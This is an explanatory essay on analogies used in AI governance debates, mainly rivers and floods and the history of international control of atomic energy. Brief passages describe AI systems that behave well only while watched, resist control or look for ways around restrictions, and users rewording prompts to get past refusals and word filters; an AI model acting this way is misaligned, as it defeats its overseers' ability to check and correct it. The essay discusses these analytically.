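# Autoimmune disease, rivers and nuclear energy as analogies for AI risk and its governance

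## How an analogy supports a policy

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and how governments should respond to them, often compare AI with something better known. One comparison is with autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body it normally defends. An AI system might likewise damage the organisation that relies on it. Another is with a river that floods a city. The city cannot get rid of the river, but it can build dykes and channels before the water rises. A third is with nuclear energy. The same physics led to both power stations and bombs, and governments responded with treaties, inspectors and safety rules that some people now want to repeat for AI.

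*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review, describes the nuclear comparison as particularly prevalent and influential, but also finds that writers use it for several purposes that do not depend on similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Much less has been written about the river and autoimmune comparisons.

### Analogy, metaphor and framing

An analogy is a claim that two things share a structure, so that what is true of one may be true of the other. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner in *Analogy* (2025), the same system of relations has to hold in both cases, whether or not the things themselves look alike. Researchers call the familiar thing the "source" and the thing it is meant to explain the "target". The mapping lists which part of the source stands for which part of the target. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry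 on metaphor, gives the mapping for "love is a journey": the travellers stand for the partners, the road for the course of the relationship, and a dead end for an impasse the couple cannot resolve.

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and it need not come with an argument. "Guardrails" is a common one in AI policy. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, found no academic analysis of the metaphors in AI safety talk, but it records a quip by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy. A headline had reported a warning from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked why, if the path is dangerous, we don't move to a different one. Anyone who asks for guardrails assumes that we will stay on the same road, and may never have argued that we should.

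Framing is the wider term. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Stone (2026) points out in *Narrative Frames* that some linguists use "frame" to mean the background knowledge that a word calls up (nobody understands "buy" without some idea of "sell" and "cost"), while others use it to mean the mapping from source to target. Entman's definition suits policy best because it includes the remedy.

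### The form of the argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy has this general form: the source resembles the target in certain known ways, and the source has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or a similar one, though this conclusion never follows with certainty.

An analogy can support a policy through the following argument. The source has features A and B, and A led to outcome C. AI also has A, so we should expect C. This argument depends on the claim that A led to C. If B caused C instead, or if A caused C only in combination with B, then AI's having A gives us no reason to expect C, even if the resemblance is striking.

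*analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a short example: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do; governments regulate cigarettes; so they should regulate AI. Here A is the capacity to do net harm. But the case for regulating cigarettes also relies on other facts, for instance that cigarettes are fairly uniform and that scientists have measured their harms well. Someone who thinks the case depends on those facts can agree that AI might do net harm, as cigarettes do, and still reject the conclusion.

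Courts regularly settle this sort of question, and one line of British cases shows how B can decide it. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer's carelessness could foreseeably cause harm (A), and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents beforehand (B). A later court extended the duty by analogy to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not help a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. Although a crane looks more like a lift than a lift looks like a bottle of ginger beer, the courts gave more weight to the chance to inspect, because its absence was part of the reason for the original duty.

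So counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. A closer match can even make the argument weaker. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less then than it does today. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

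The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy becomes unacceptable once we learn that the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid, and the comparison was very influential until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can say which features are essential without knowing what the analogy is supposed to prove, and describes a later account by Paul Bartha. Bartha asks for a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the outcome. He then asks whether the target lacks anything on which that connection depended. He calls such a gap a critical disanalogy. In practice, this means finding out what produced the outcome in the source before looking at AI.

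### Explaining, predicting and copying

How similar two things must be for an analogy to work depends on its use. An analogy that explains an idea needs very little similarity. For example, teachers compare electric current with water in a pipe. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. Other differences between electricity and water don't matter here, and students no longer need the comparison once they understand the relation.

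Prediction requires more, because the process that produced the outcome in the source must also operate in the target. It also matters how strong the prediction is meant to be. An analogy may only show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that points attract the fluid, and asked whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, and concluded only that somebody should try the experiment. People who compare AI with a past disaster often have the same kind of evidence as Franklin, but they cannot safely run the experiment, and they and their readers can easily move from thinking "this could happen" to thinking "this will probably happen".

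The choice of analogy can also influence a decision before anyone has checked how well the analogy fits. In 1965 officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued over whether Vietnam was more like Munich, which would justify escalation, or more like Korea, a quagmire to avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation recounts this dispute in an essay on AI metaphors and concludes that both comparisons misled in different ways. Gentner reports an experiment in which participants had to devise a persuasive analogy for a scenario that shared its underlying plot with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also closely resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low. If people in AI policy behave the same way, the comparisons they think of first will tend to be those that resemble AI on the surface, and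 the popularity of a comparison is weak evidence that the causes match.

Copying an institution requires a different kind of similarity. An agency can do its job because it has something to control, such as a product that nobody may sell without a licence, so AI must have something similar that an agency could control. AI might lack this even if it shares all of a source's dangers, or have it while sharing few of them. The Rockefeller essay compares two proposals. "An FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, implies that government inspects and approves AI applications. "An MPAA for AI", after the film industry's Motion Picture Association of America, implies that the industry regulates itself. Both obscure the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology that businesses use across most of the economy, not a distinct industry or set of products. This is a bigger problem for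 the FDA model. A regulator can test whether a drug works for its stated use, but the makers of a general AI model cannot list its uses in advance, so a regulator would first have to decide what it was approving the model for.

Some writers take one lesson from an analogy and reject other parts of the comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which deals with the most capable general models, draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, and concludes that early action and public transparency matter. It adds that AI companies do not necessarily share those companies' motives or face the same incentives. The caveat is fair, but it weakens the argument, because disclosure rules would have been valuable for tobacco largely because the companies had reason to conceal what they knew. If AI companies lack that incentive, the case for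 disclosure rests on the weaker ground that they know more about their products than regulators do. That may well be enough to justify disclosure rules, but it is not quite the argument the tobacco example suggests.

### Maas's survey of AI analogies

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the researcher Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups.

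| Group | What the analogies describe | Examples | What one of them emphasises to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, brain, alien | Black box: opacity and a lack of accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, "stochastic parrot" | Agent: incentives and the problems of delegation |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, legal entity | Animal: protection from abuse, and who is liable |
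| Function | How people use AI, or could | Judge, nuclear weapons, electricity | Nuclear weapons: races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended risks and side-effects | Pollutant, revolutionary technology | Pollutant: the energy cost of training |

Maas lists nuclear weapons as an example of a "critical strategic asset". The list does not include rivers or autoimmune disease, but Maas does not present it as exhaustive.

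Maas argues that metaphors affect technology and law at five stages. The first is invention. On one account, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped sustain engineers' support for electric cars in the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its EV1. Second, metaphors influence which academic fields study a technology's effects, and with which methods. Third, they influence which of those effects reach the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who stressed the visceral injuries from blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines did better than later campaigners against "killer robots". Fourth, the description policymakers adopt favours some policy instruments over others. Calling AI a "product", for example, favours product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development. The fifth stage is legislation and the courts. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, the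 plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Some have replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would favour the defendants.

These cases mostly show that a metaphor and a policy appeared together, not that one caused the other. For example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and the government later created US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarising Maas, calls the term strategic rhetoric that helped to justify the military's role. But the military may have chosen the term because it already wanted that role. Experiments that test whether metaphors change opinions can at least partly distinguish between these explanations.

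Maas also holds that a metaphor or analogy cannot, in some sense, be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a metaphor on its own, but an analogical argument includes a claim about what produced an outcome, and that claim can be false.

### The "analogy trap"

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises analogies more broadly, calling the habit of comparing AI with older technologies an "analogy trap". It argues that policymakers fit AI into an existing category, such as software, platform or infrastructure, because each category already has its own laws, and that they end up using several categories at once. On this reading, the European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as products that must pass a conformity assessment, as infrastructure within regulated sectors, and as intermediaries with disclosure duties. Comparisons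 with nuclear plants, aviation and medicines are a little better because they are useful for some risks, but they assume that regulators can specify and contain the risks in advance, which is doubtful for systems that adapt.

The categories do overlap, but that does not show that they are mistaken. A car is a product, a source of pollution and a machine that only a licensed driver may use, and different laws deal with each of these aspects. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that policymakers often reason by analogy successfully. They also use images of their own, comparing AI to a gorilla in the room that nobody acknowledges and to the rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing, in which policymakers see only the duck.

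Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues draw their analogy from institutions rather than from other technologies. They argue that law came to treat corporations and states as actors because people already had to negotiate with them and respond to what they did. People now respond to some AI systems in the same way, they say, as when a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system has flagged it. They therefore count those systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The obvious difference is property. A corporation can hold assets and answer a lawsuit, which is a large part of why treating it as an actor gives anyone a remedy, but an AI system has no assets to lose. This difference doesn't defeat their proposal, because they don't propose legal personhood for AI, but it does limit what they can borrow from corporate law.

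### Four questions for any comparison

Maas closes with a checklist for people who use or hear such comparisons. It reduces to four questions, which apply to floods, diseases and reactors alike:

1. Which part of the source stands for which part of AI?
2. Which features of AI does the comparison bring out?
3. Which features does it hide?
4. Which remedy does it favour?

The common description of AI development as a "race" is a convenient example. The runners stand for companies or countries and the distance for technical capability, but it is unclear what the finishing line stands for. The analogy emphasises speed and rank. Stone, drawing on earlier work, notes that it overshadows safety and ethical concerns. It also makes it hard to see that the companies or countries might agree to slow down. The analogy supports more investment and fewer restrictions, since any rule that slows one runner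 appears to help the others.

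## The river that floods a city, from Machiavelli to AI

The best-known version of the river comparison is in chapter 25 of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which he wrote in 1513. There, a flooding river stands for fortune, meaning the events that rulers do not control. Many of his contemporaries had lived through so much upheaval that they thought planning was pointless. Machiavelli partly agreed, guessing that fortune decides about half of what we do and leaves the other half, or a little less, to us. When the river floods, it sweeps away trees and buildings, and people can only flee. But in fair weather they can build barriers and canals so that the next flood drains away or does less damage.

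Machiavelli was explaining why foreign armies had overrun Italy, which he called a country without barriers, unlike Germany, Spain and France. With proper defences, he wrote, the invasion would have changed less, or would not have come at all. The second possibility doesn't fit a river, because a dyke doesn't affect the rain, whereas strong defences may lead an invader to attack somebody else. Machiavelli blurs this difference by writing that fortune turns her forces to where she knows there are no barriers. The difference matters for AI because some of the danger comes from people who look for the weakest point in a defence.

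After the passage about dykes and canals, Machiavelli argues in the same chapter that rulers fail because they cannot change their habits when circumstances change. He describes how Pope Julius II marched on Bologna before Venice, Spain and France had agreed to it, and succeeded because he didn't wait. He concludes, in a notoriously violent comparison of fortune to a woman, that it is better to be bold than cautious. Someone who wants AI companies to prepare slowly and someone who wants them to move first could both quote the chapter.

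Machiavelli used the river mainly to make a point about timing, while the Chinese legend of Yu is about method. In the legend, the emperor Yao ordered a man named Gun to control the country's floods. Gun spent more than nine years building dykes and dams, and they failed. His son Yu studied the failure, then spent 13 years dredging the riverbeds and digging canals that carried floodwater into the fields. He later founded China's first dynasty. Machiavelli recommended both dams and channels, and the legend isn't good evidence that channels work better, because historians have no contemporary evidence that Yu existed. His name first appears on vessels made about a thousand years after his supposed death.

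### Water, dams and channels in writing about AI

In the AI version of the analogy, the water stands for what AI systems can do, and the city for the society around them. Dams stand for limits, such as a rule that no company may release a model until it has passed certain tests. Channels stand for ways of directing AI toward particular uses, such as public funding for AI in medical research. Fair weather is the time before a dangerous capability arrives.

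Few writers on AI use either story directly. Evriviades (2025) opens the newspaper article *Diplomacy Machiavelli and AI* by saying that Machiavelli's leader, who once tamed rivers and armies, must now tame algorithms, biases and fast feedback loops. This is just an allusion, and "tame" overstates Machiavelli's view, which was that preparation could only reduce the damage.

Edo Segal (2026) develops the river at much greater length in *You On AI*. He describes intelligence as a force of nature that has flowed "from atoms to algorithms" and that people cannot stop. But he thinks they can redirect it, as beavers redirect a large flow with a small structure in the right place. Unlike the beaver, he argues, people who refuse to use AI and people who only want to speed it up are both passive. A companion page, You On AI Field Guide's *The Beaver's Dam*, adds that a beaver dam slows the water without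 blocking it, and that the beaver has to repair it every day. The point about repair applies well to AI, because a safety test designed for last year's models may miss what this year's can do. The page also concludes that most regulators are building walls, by prohibiting particular uses, when they should be building dams. But the analogy can't show whether a particular use of AI is harmful enough to ban.

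*When the AI Dam Breaks* (2025), an online forum post, comes closest to Yu, although it doesn't mention him. It warns about AI systems that behave well only because researchers are watching them. It compares controlling such systems to damming a river whose pressure keeps rising, so that the dam has to gain strength faster than the water does. The post proposes channelling the water instead, through a legal framework that gives AI systems some freedoms and makes them responsible for what they do, so that they gain more by cooperating than by resisting. One commenter replied that giving an AI system a favourable direction to flow in is what alignment means. Researchers already want systems whose values match ours, so that nobody has to steer them afterwards, and the post doesn't explain how a legal framework would achieve that.

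The post also makes two doubtful claims about dams, that they work only if the pressure stays constant or falls and that every dam that breaks must break in a big way. Engineers expect the water to rise, and they build spillways to release it before it overtops the dam. In August 1975 a typhoon did lead to the collapse of the Banqiao Dam and 61 others in the Chinese province of Henan, and estimates of the dead range from 26,000 to 240,000. But engineering flaws and bad policy contributed to that disaster, so it is as much a reason to build dams properly as to do without them.

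Segal and the forum author also mean different things by water. Segal's river is intelligence in general, so a channel is a useful application of AI's capability. In the forum post, the water is an AI system's resistance to human control, so a channel is a concession to what the system wants. Few people who like the phrase "channelling AI" have agreed to make such concessions.

### Flood probabilities and the levee effect

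Flood engineers typically decide how high to build by collecting the river's highest level in each past year, estimating how often it reaches a given height, and choosing a level of protection. A common choice is the flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, often called the "hundred-year flood". Despite the name, a family that lives on the flood plain for 30 years has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one, because the chance of avoiding one every year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. Over a hundred years, the chance of at least one flood is about 63%. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's flood doesn't affect the next.

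The same arithmetic applies to AI. A small yearly chance of disaster becomes a large one over enough years. But we don't know the yearly chance for AI, and it would change as companies replace their models. By contrast, records show that the Yellow River flooded 1,593 times and made 26 major changes of course between 602 BCE and 1946. That is almost two floods every three years and one change of course every century, which matches an old Chinese saying about the river. We have no such record for severe AI accidents. Nuclear engineers have also had few major accidents to learn from, though they can at least test a reactor's parts separately.

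Flood protection can increase flood damage because it tends to draw people and property into the protected area, which raises the loss when the protection fails. This idea, known as the "levee effect", is usually traced to the American geographer Gilbert White in the 1940s.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a town has property worth 100 units on a flood plain, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a flood that destroys all of it. The expected yearly loss is 5 units. The town then builds a levee that cuts the chance to 1 in 100, which would reduce the expected loss to 1 if nothing else changed. But people now think the land is safe, and they build on it until the property there is worth 800. The expected yearly loss rises to 8, more than before the levee, and each flood destroys eight times as much. The levee lowers the expected loss only if the property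 stays below 500 units.

The levee may still have been a good decision. The town has gained 700 units of property, and the owners may reasonably think this is worth some extra risk. But the risk is a problem if they don't know about it or expect somebody else to pay for the damage.

Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital might check an AI system's recommendations carefully while the system often makes mistakes. If the developer then cuts the error rate by four-fifths, the hospital might stop checking, use the system for eight times as many patients, and lay off the staff who could do the work without it. It would then have more errors in total and be less able to recover from them. The analogy can't show whether safeguards on AI often have this effect, but it suggests measuring whether reliance on a system grows faster than its failures decline.

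The Mississippi flood of 1927 shows the danger of relying on one kind of protection. For decades the US Army Corps of Engineers had depended on levees alone along the lower river, because its engineers believed that a confined river would scour its bed deeper and make room for the water. In the spring of 1927 the river broke through the levees in many places, covered roughly 70,000 square kilometres and drove more than 600,000 people from their homes. The following year Congress approved a plan that added spillways and floodways, where engineers could let water out on purpose. Embankments on the Yellow River raised the riverbed instead of deepening it, because silt settled between them.

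An AI company would repeat the Corps's mistake if it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests but had no plan for users who got around the refusals. An AI equivalent of the floodway is harder to find, but the nearest is probably a way to keep the harm tolerable when something goes wrong, such as making sure a hospital can still treat patients after it switches the AI system off.

### People downstream

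The 1927 flood also shows how protecting one group can mean flooding another. In April, after pressure from New Orleans bankers, the authorities dynamited a levee below the city to lower the river. The water flooded the less powerful parishes of St Bernard and Plaquemines, whose residents received little compensation. Levees had already broken upstream, which would probably have spared the city anyway.

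Orange Pill Wiki's *Dams Without Foundations*, another companion to Segal's book, makes this complaint about AI. It asks who builds the dams, with what resources and on whose behalf. It says the European Union's AI Act protects people in Europe but not a student in Dhaka, who uses an AI coding tool under an American company's rules. It also argues that a country with weak institutions may gain very little from copying a strong law, because nobody has the means to enforce it. It proposes giving people downstream a part in designing the rules.

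The page attributes these arguments to Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies technology and poverty, but readers should not take them as his. According to a note on the longer companion text, You On AI's *Kentaro Toyama — On AI*, an AI model called Opus wrote that text as a simulation of his thought, and he did not endorse it.

The argument about Dhaka is weaker than the one about the Louisiana parishes. The authorities made the people of St Bernard worse off than if they had left the levee alone. The European law leaves the student unprotected, but that alone doesn't make her worse off than she would be without the law. To show that it did, one would need evidence that it caused companies to move risky tests or products to countries without such a law. If that happened, Europe would owe those countries something, much as a city that floods its neighbours owes them compensation.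 Otherwise, the case for helping them rests on need.

### Whether the river makes AI look inevitable

Critics of the river comparison say it hides the fact that companies decided to build AI systems, whereas nobody decided that the Mississippi should exist. You On AI Field Guide's *The River as Mythology* explains this objection in detail. It draws on *Mythologies* (1957), in which the French critic Roland Barthes described how people come to see arrangements that somebody made as simply the way things are. The page argues that calling AI a river makes companies' decisions look like currents that nobody is responsible for. These decisions include training models on people's writing without their explicit consent, designing them for speed and engagement, and selling them in a market where a few firms collect most of the gains. The page presents this argument as an application of Jean Baudrillard's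 philosophy, but Baudrillard died in 2007 and can't have said it about Segal's book.

Segal has a reply in his discussion of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He says that the dams people built around the technology determined the outcome, rather than the technology itself. On this view, people choose what dams to build, so someone who calls AI a river can still hold governments and companies responsible for its effects.

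The reply answers only part of the objection. It leaves people free to decide what happens once AI exists, but not whether companies should build a given system, or how quickly. As the Field Guide page observes, the beaver never asks whether the river should be a river. For AI that question is practical, because a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, needs chips, electricity and a great deal of money, and somebody can refuse to supply them. Competition may make refusal unlikely, since another company or country would go ahead, but showing this takes evidence about companies and countries, which the river analogy doesn't provide.

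A reservoir would be a better comparison for AI than a river, because somebody builds it, profits from it, and can drain it. In 1860s England, a mill owner named Rylands had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. The reservoir comparison suggests holding AI's owners responsible for the harm it does, instead of relying, as with a river, on public works that taxpayers usually fund.

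Willy De Backer (2026) prefers the analogy of a flood that somebody started. *When the flooding cannot be stopped* retells Goethe's 1797 poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. When he chops the broom in two, both halves fetch water. In the poem the sorcerer comes home and ends the flood, but De Backer worries that AI has no sorcerer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most AI companies can already shut their systems down. De Backer replies that the companies therefore know the word, but would lose the most by saying it. His analogy improves on the river because it allows for the water to be stopped, which raises the question of who has the authority and the motive to stop it.

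Rivers also differ from some AI risks because water doesn't search for weaknesses in the defences against it. It gets through a gap in a dyke because it runs downhill. A criminal who wants help from an AI model can try a hundred wordings and share the one that works. An AI system with aims that its developers did not intend might also look for ways around its restrictions. Machiavelli's invading army is a better analogy for these risks than his river, because a defence can become less effective each time an opponent learns something about it. A flood defence that withstands the highest recorded flood will probably withstand the same flood again.

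### Waves, tsunamis and guardrails

Other writers describe AI as a wave. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman uses the term for a group of technologies, chiefly AI and synthetic biology, that become cheaper and spread as earlier technologies did. He thinks history gives little hope of containing them, but argues that we have to try. Calling them a wave weakens that argument, because people can't contain a wave.

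A tsunami leaves even less room for choice. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, has used the word for AI's effect on jobs. An editorial from *The Economist*, which Mint carried in early 2026, quotes her but argues that society has more time than she suggests. American white-collar employment had risen by 3 million since the launch of ChatGPT. Factories took 40 to 50 years to become more productive after electricity came into commercial use in the 1880s, because their owners had to redesign them. The editorial recommends that governments and companies use the delay to find out which workers are most exposed, reform education, keep labour markets flexible and go on hiring young people.

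If the editorial is right about the delay, "tsunami" is the wrong word, because people warned of a tsunami have only minutes or hours to flee, while a river that rises over several years leaves time to build. The electricity example is weak evidence about the speed of AI, however, since a company can start using new software without rebuilding its factory. Segal's website uses both "river of intelligence" and "AI tsunami", although the beaver analogy suits only the river.

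Water also appears in an argument against AI "guardrails". A 2026 essay in Fair Observer says that a guardrail on a cliff road works because the rail and the car are both solid, and the rail has no effect on the car until they touch. The author argues that an AI model is more like a liquid and goes around anything rigid. His example is a chatbot that ends a conversation when the word "suicide" appears. A user can get around this rule by choosing other words. He argues that a softer barrier would make disaster less likely without preventing it, and would also make the model's answers worse. He concludes that guardrails will either fail or stop the AI from working.

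He is right about the word filter, because people can express the same thought in countless ways. But a company can also put limits outside the model. If a program has no permission to send email, the model's fluency won't help it send one. His standard is also too strict. Every flood defence makes disaster less likely without ruling it out, and a town is still right to protect itself against the 1% flood even though a larger one may come.

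### Adaptation as flood preparation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, is the closest counterpart in AI policy to Machiavelli's advice to prepare for floods in fair weather, though its argument does not depend on the river analogy. They observe that most proposals for managing AI risk try to control which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. Such control becomes harder as more developers learn to build the systems, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore also recommend adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

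Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage. Flood planners can similarly keep houses off the flood plain, put a wall around the hospital, and pay for repairs afterwards. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on a water company, avoidance might mean penalties that deter the attacker, defence might mean fixing the flaws in the company's software, and remedy might mean backups and manual controls. Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and the loss of control to AI decision-makers. They also describe adaptation as a cycle that society has to repeat, much as a beaver repairs its dam every day. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

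The scheme improves on the river comparison by treating the spread of AI as something policy can change. Limiting AI development and preparing for its effects can then support each other, because slower development gives people more time to prepare. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support slower innovation for this reason. The *Economist* editorial calls a worldwide halt a fantasy and relies on the natural delay between an invention and its widespread use.

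That delay helps much more with some risks than others. AI can eliminate millions of jobs only after thousands of companies have adopted it, so governments should see much of the change coming. A cyberattack may need only one group with access to one capable model. The fair weather could then end the day the model becomes available, and the water company would need to have fixed its software by that day.

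## International control of atomic energy as a model for AI, 1933 to 2024

The best-known case of an eminent expert dismissing a dangerous capability comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's *Times*. It annoyed him, and soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases two neutrons, each of these can split another atom, so the number of atoms splitting doubles at every step. After 80 steps it is about 1.2 million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

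Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, retells the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to argue against AI researchers who say that machines as capable as people are impossible, or too far off to worry about. The story works well for this, since one counterexample is enough to show that an eminent scientist's denial isn't proof.

The story of Rutherford and Szilard is weaker as evidence about timing. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until December 1938, the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was also right about the method he was discussing, firing protons at atoms, which used far more energy than it released. Experts have also been too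 optimistic about nuclear energy. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and no power station uses it yet.

Szilard worried about who else might have his idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He patented it, gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later urged other physicists not to publish their work on fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes two studies of this period by people interested in AI. Katja Grace (2015) found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord (2022) stresses that Soviet spies defeated even the security at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the bomb. He concludes that AI developers can't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their rivals will be close behind,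 leaving them little time for it.

The American government also gave away useful information in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's great cost and define what people could safely reveal. He also believed, wrongly, that the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

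### Three plans for controlling the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI because in those years influential people in the only country with the atomic bomb seriously considered giving it up. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. The same year, two senior American science officials warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

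In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed a detailed proposal for the US State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspection alone would not work, because if countries could run their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to guess what the owners meant to do with the product. They proposed instead that a United Nations authority should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who opened a mine or plant of this kind would be breaking the rules, whatever their reason. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left holding them all if the arrangement collapsed. It would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed could be made unusable in a bomb.

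President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch rewrote the plan, and on 14 June 1946 he told the members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech fearful and prophetic. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a Soviet plan.

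| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | A UN authority owns all mines and runs the dangerous plants | The authority runs the dangerous plants, while private companies may mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The US hands them over in stages | The US hands them over in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
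| Violations | Other countries get early warning and respond | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the veto remains |

The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared Baruch's version of the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. He argued that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which mattered very little because the other countries could act against one that broke the treaty with or without a vote, and the real sanction would be the threat of war.

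Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that better diplomacy would not have removed. Inspectors would have needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret bomb programme, but anyone who saw that much would also have known where to aim an attack. An AI agency could face a similar difficulty, because an inspector who studies a company's code closely enough to rule out a forbidden project may also learn how the company builds its models.

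In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then neither the American nor the Soviet government expected an agreement, and both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were too confident to bargain. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

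The failure also encouraged more violent proposals. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot wanted the United States to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

The failure to agree on international control of atomic energy is a single case, so Zaidi and Dafoe don't conclude from it that international control of a dangerous technology is impossible. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two sides being roughly equal in strength, but they find the early stages surprisingly hopeful. A plan that would normally have looked naive became official American policy, because the weapon was alarming and a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who draw a narrower lesson from the Soviet refusal.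 They conclude that a country can't expect its rivals to see a plan as fair if the plan preserves that country's technological lead. That lesson applies directly to any proposal in which American AI companies keep their most capable models while everyone else accepts limits.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty of 1968

In 1946 the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which banned exchanges of information with other countries, even about industrial uses. By the end of 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and President Eisenhower changed course. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN that December, he offered to share civilian nuclear technology and proposed an international agency to oversee it. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finds that he also wanted to make nuclear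 development look legitimate despite its risks, to turn public attention away from weapons, and to shape the new world order.

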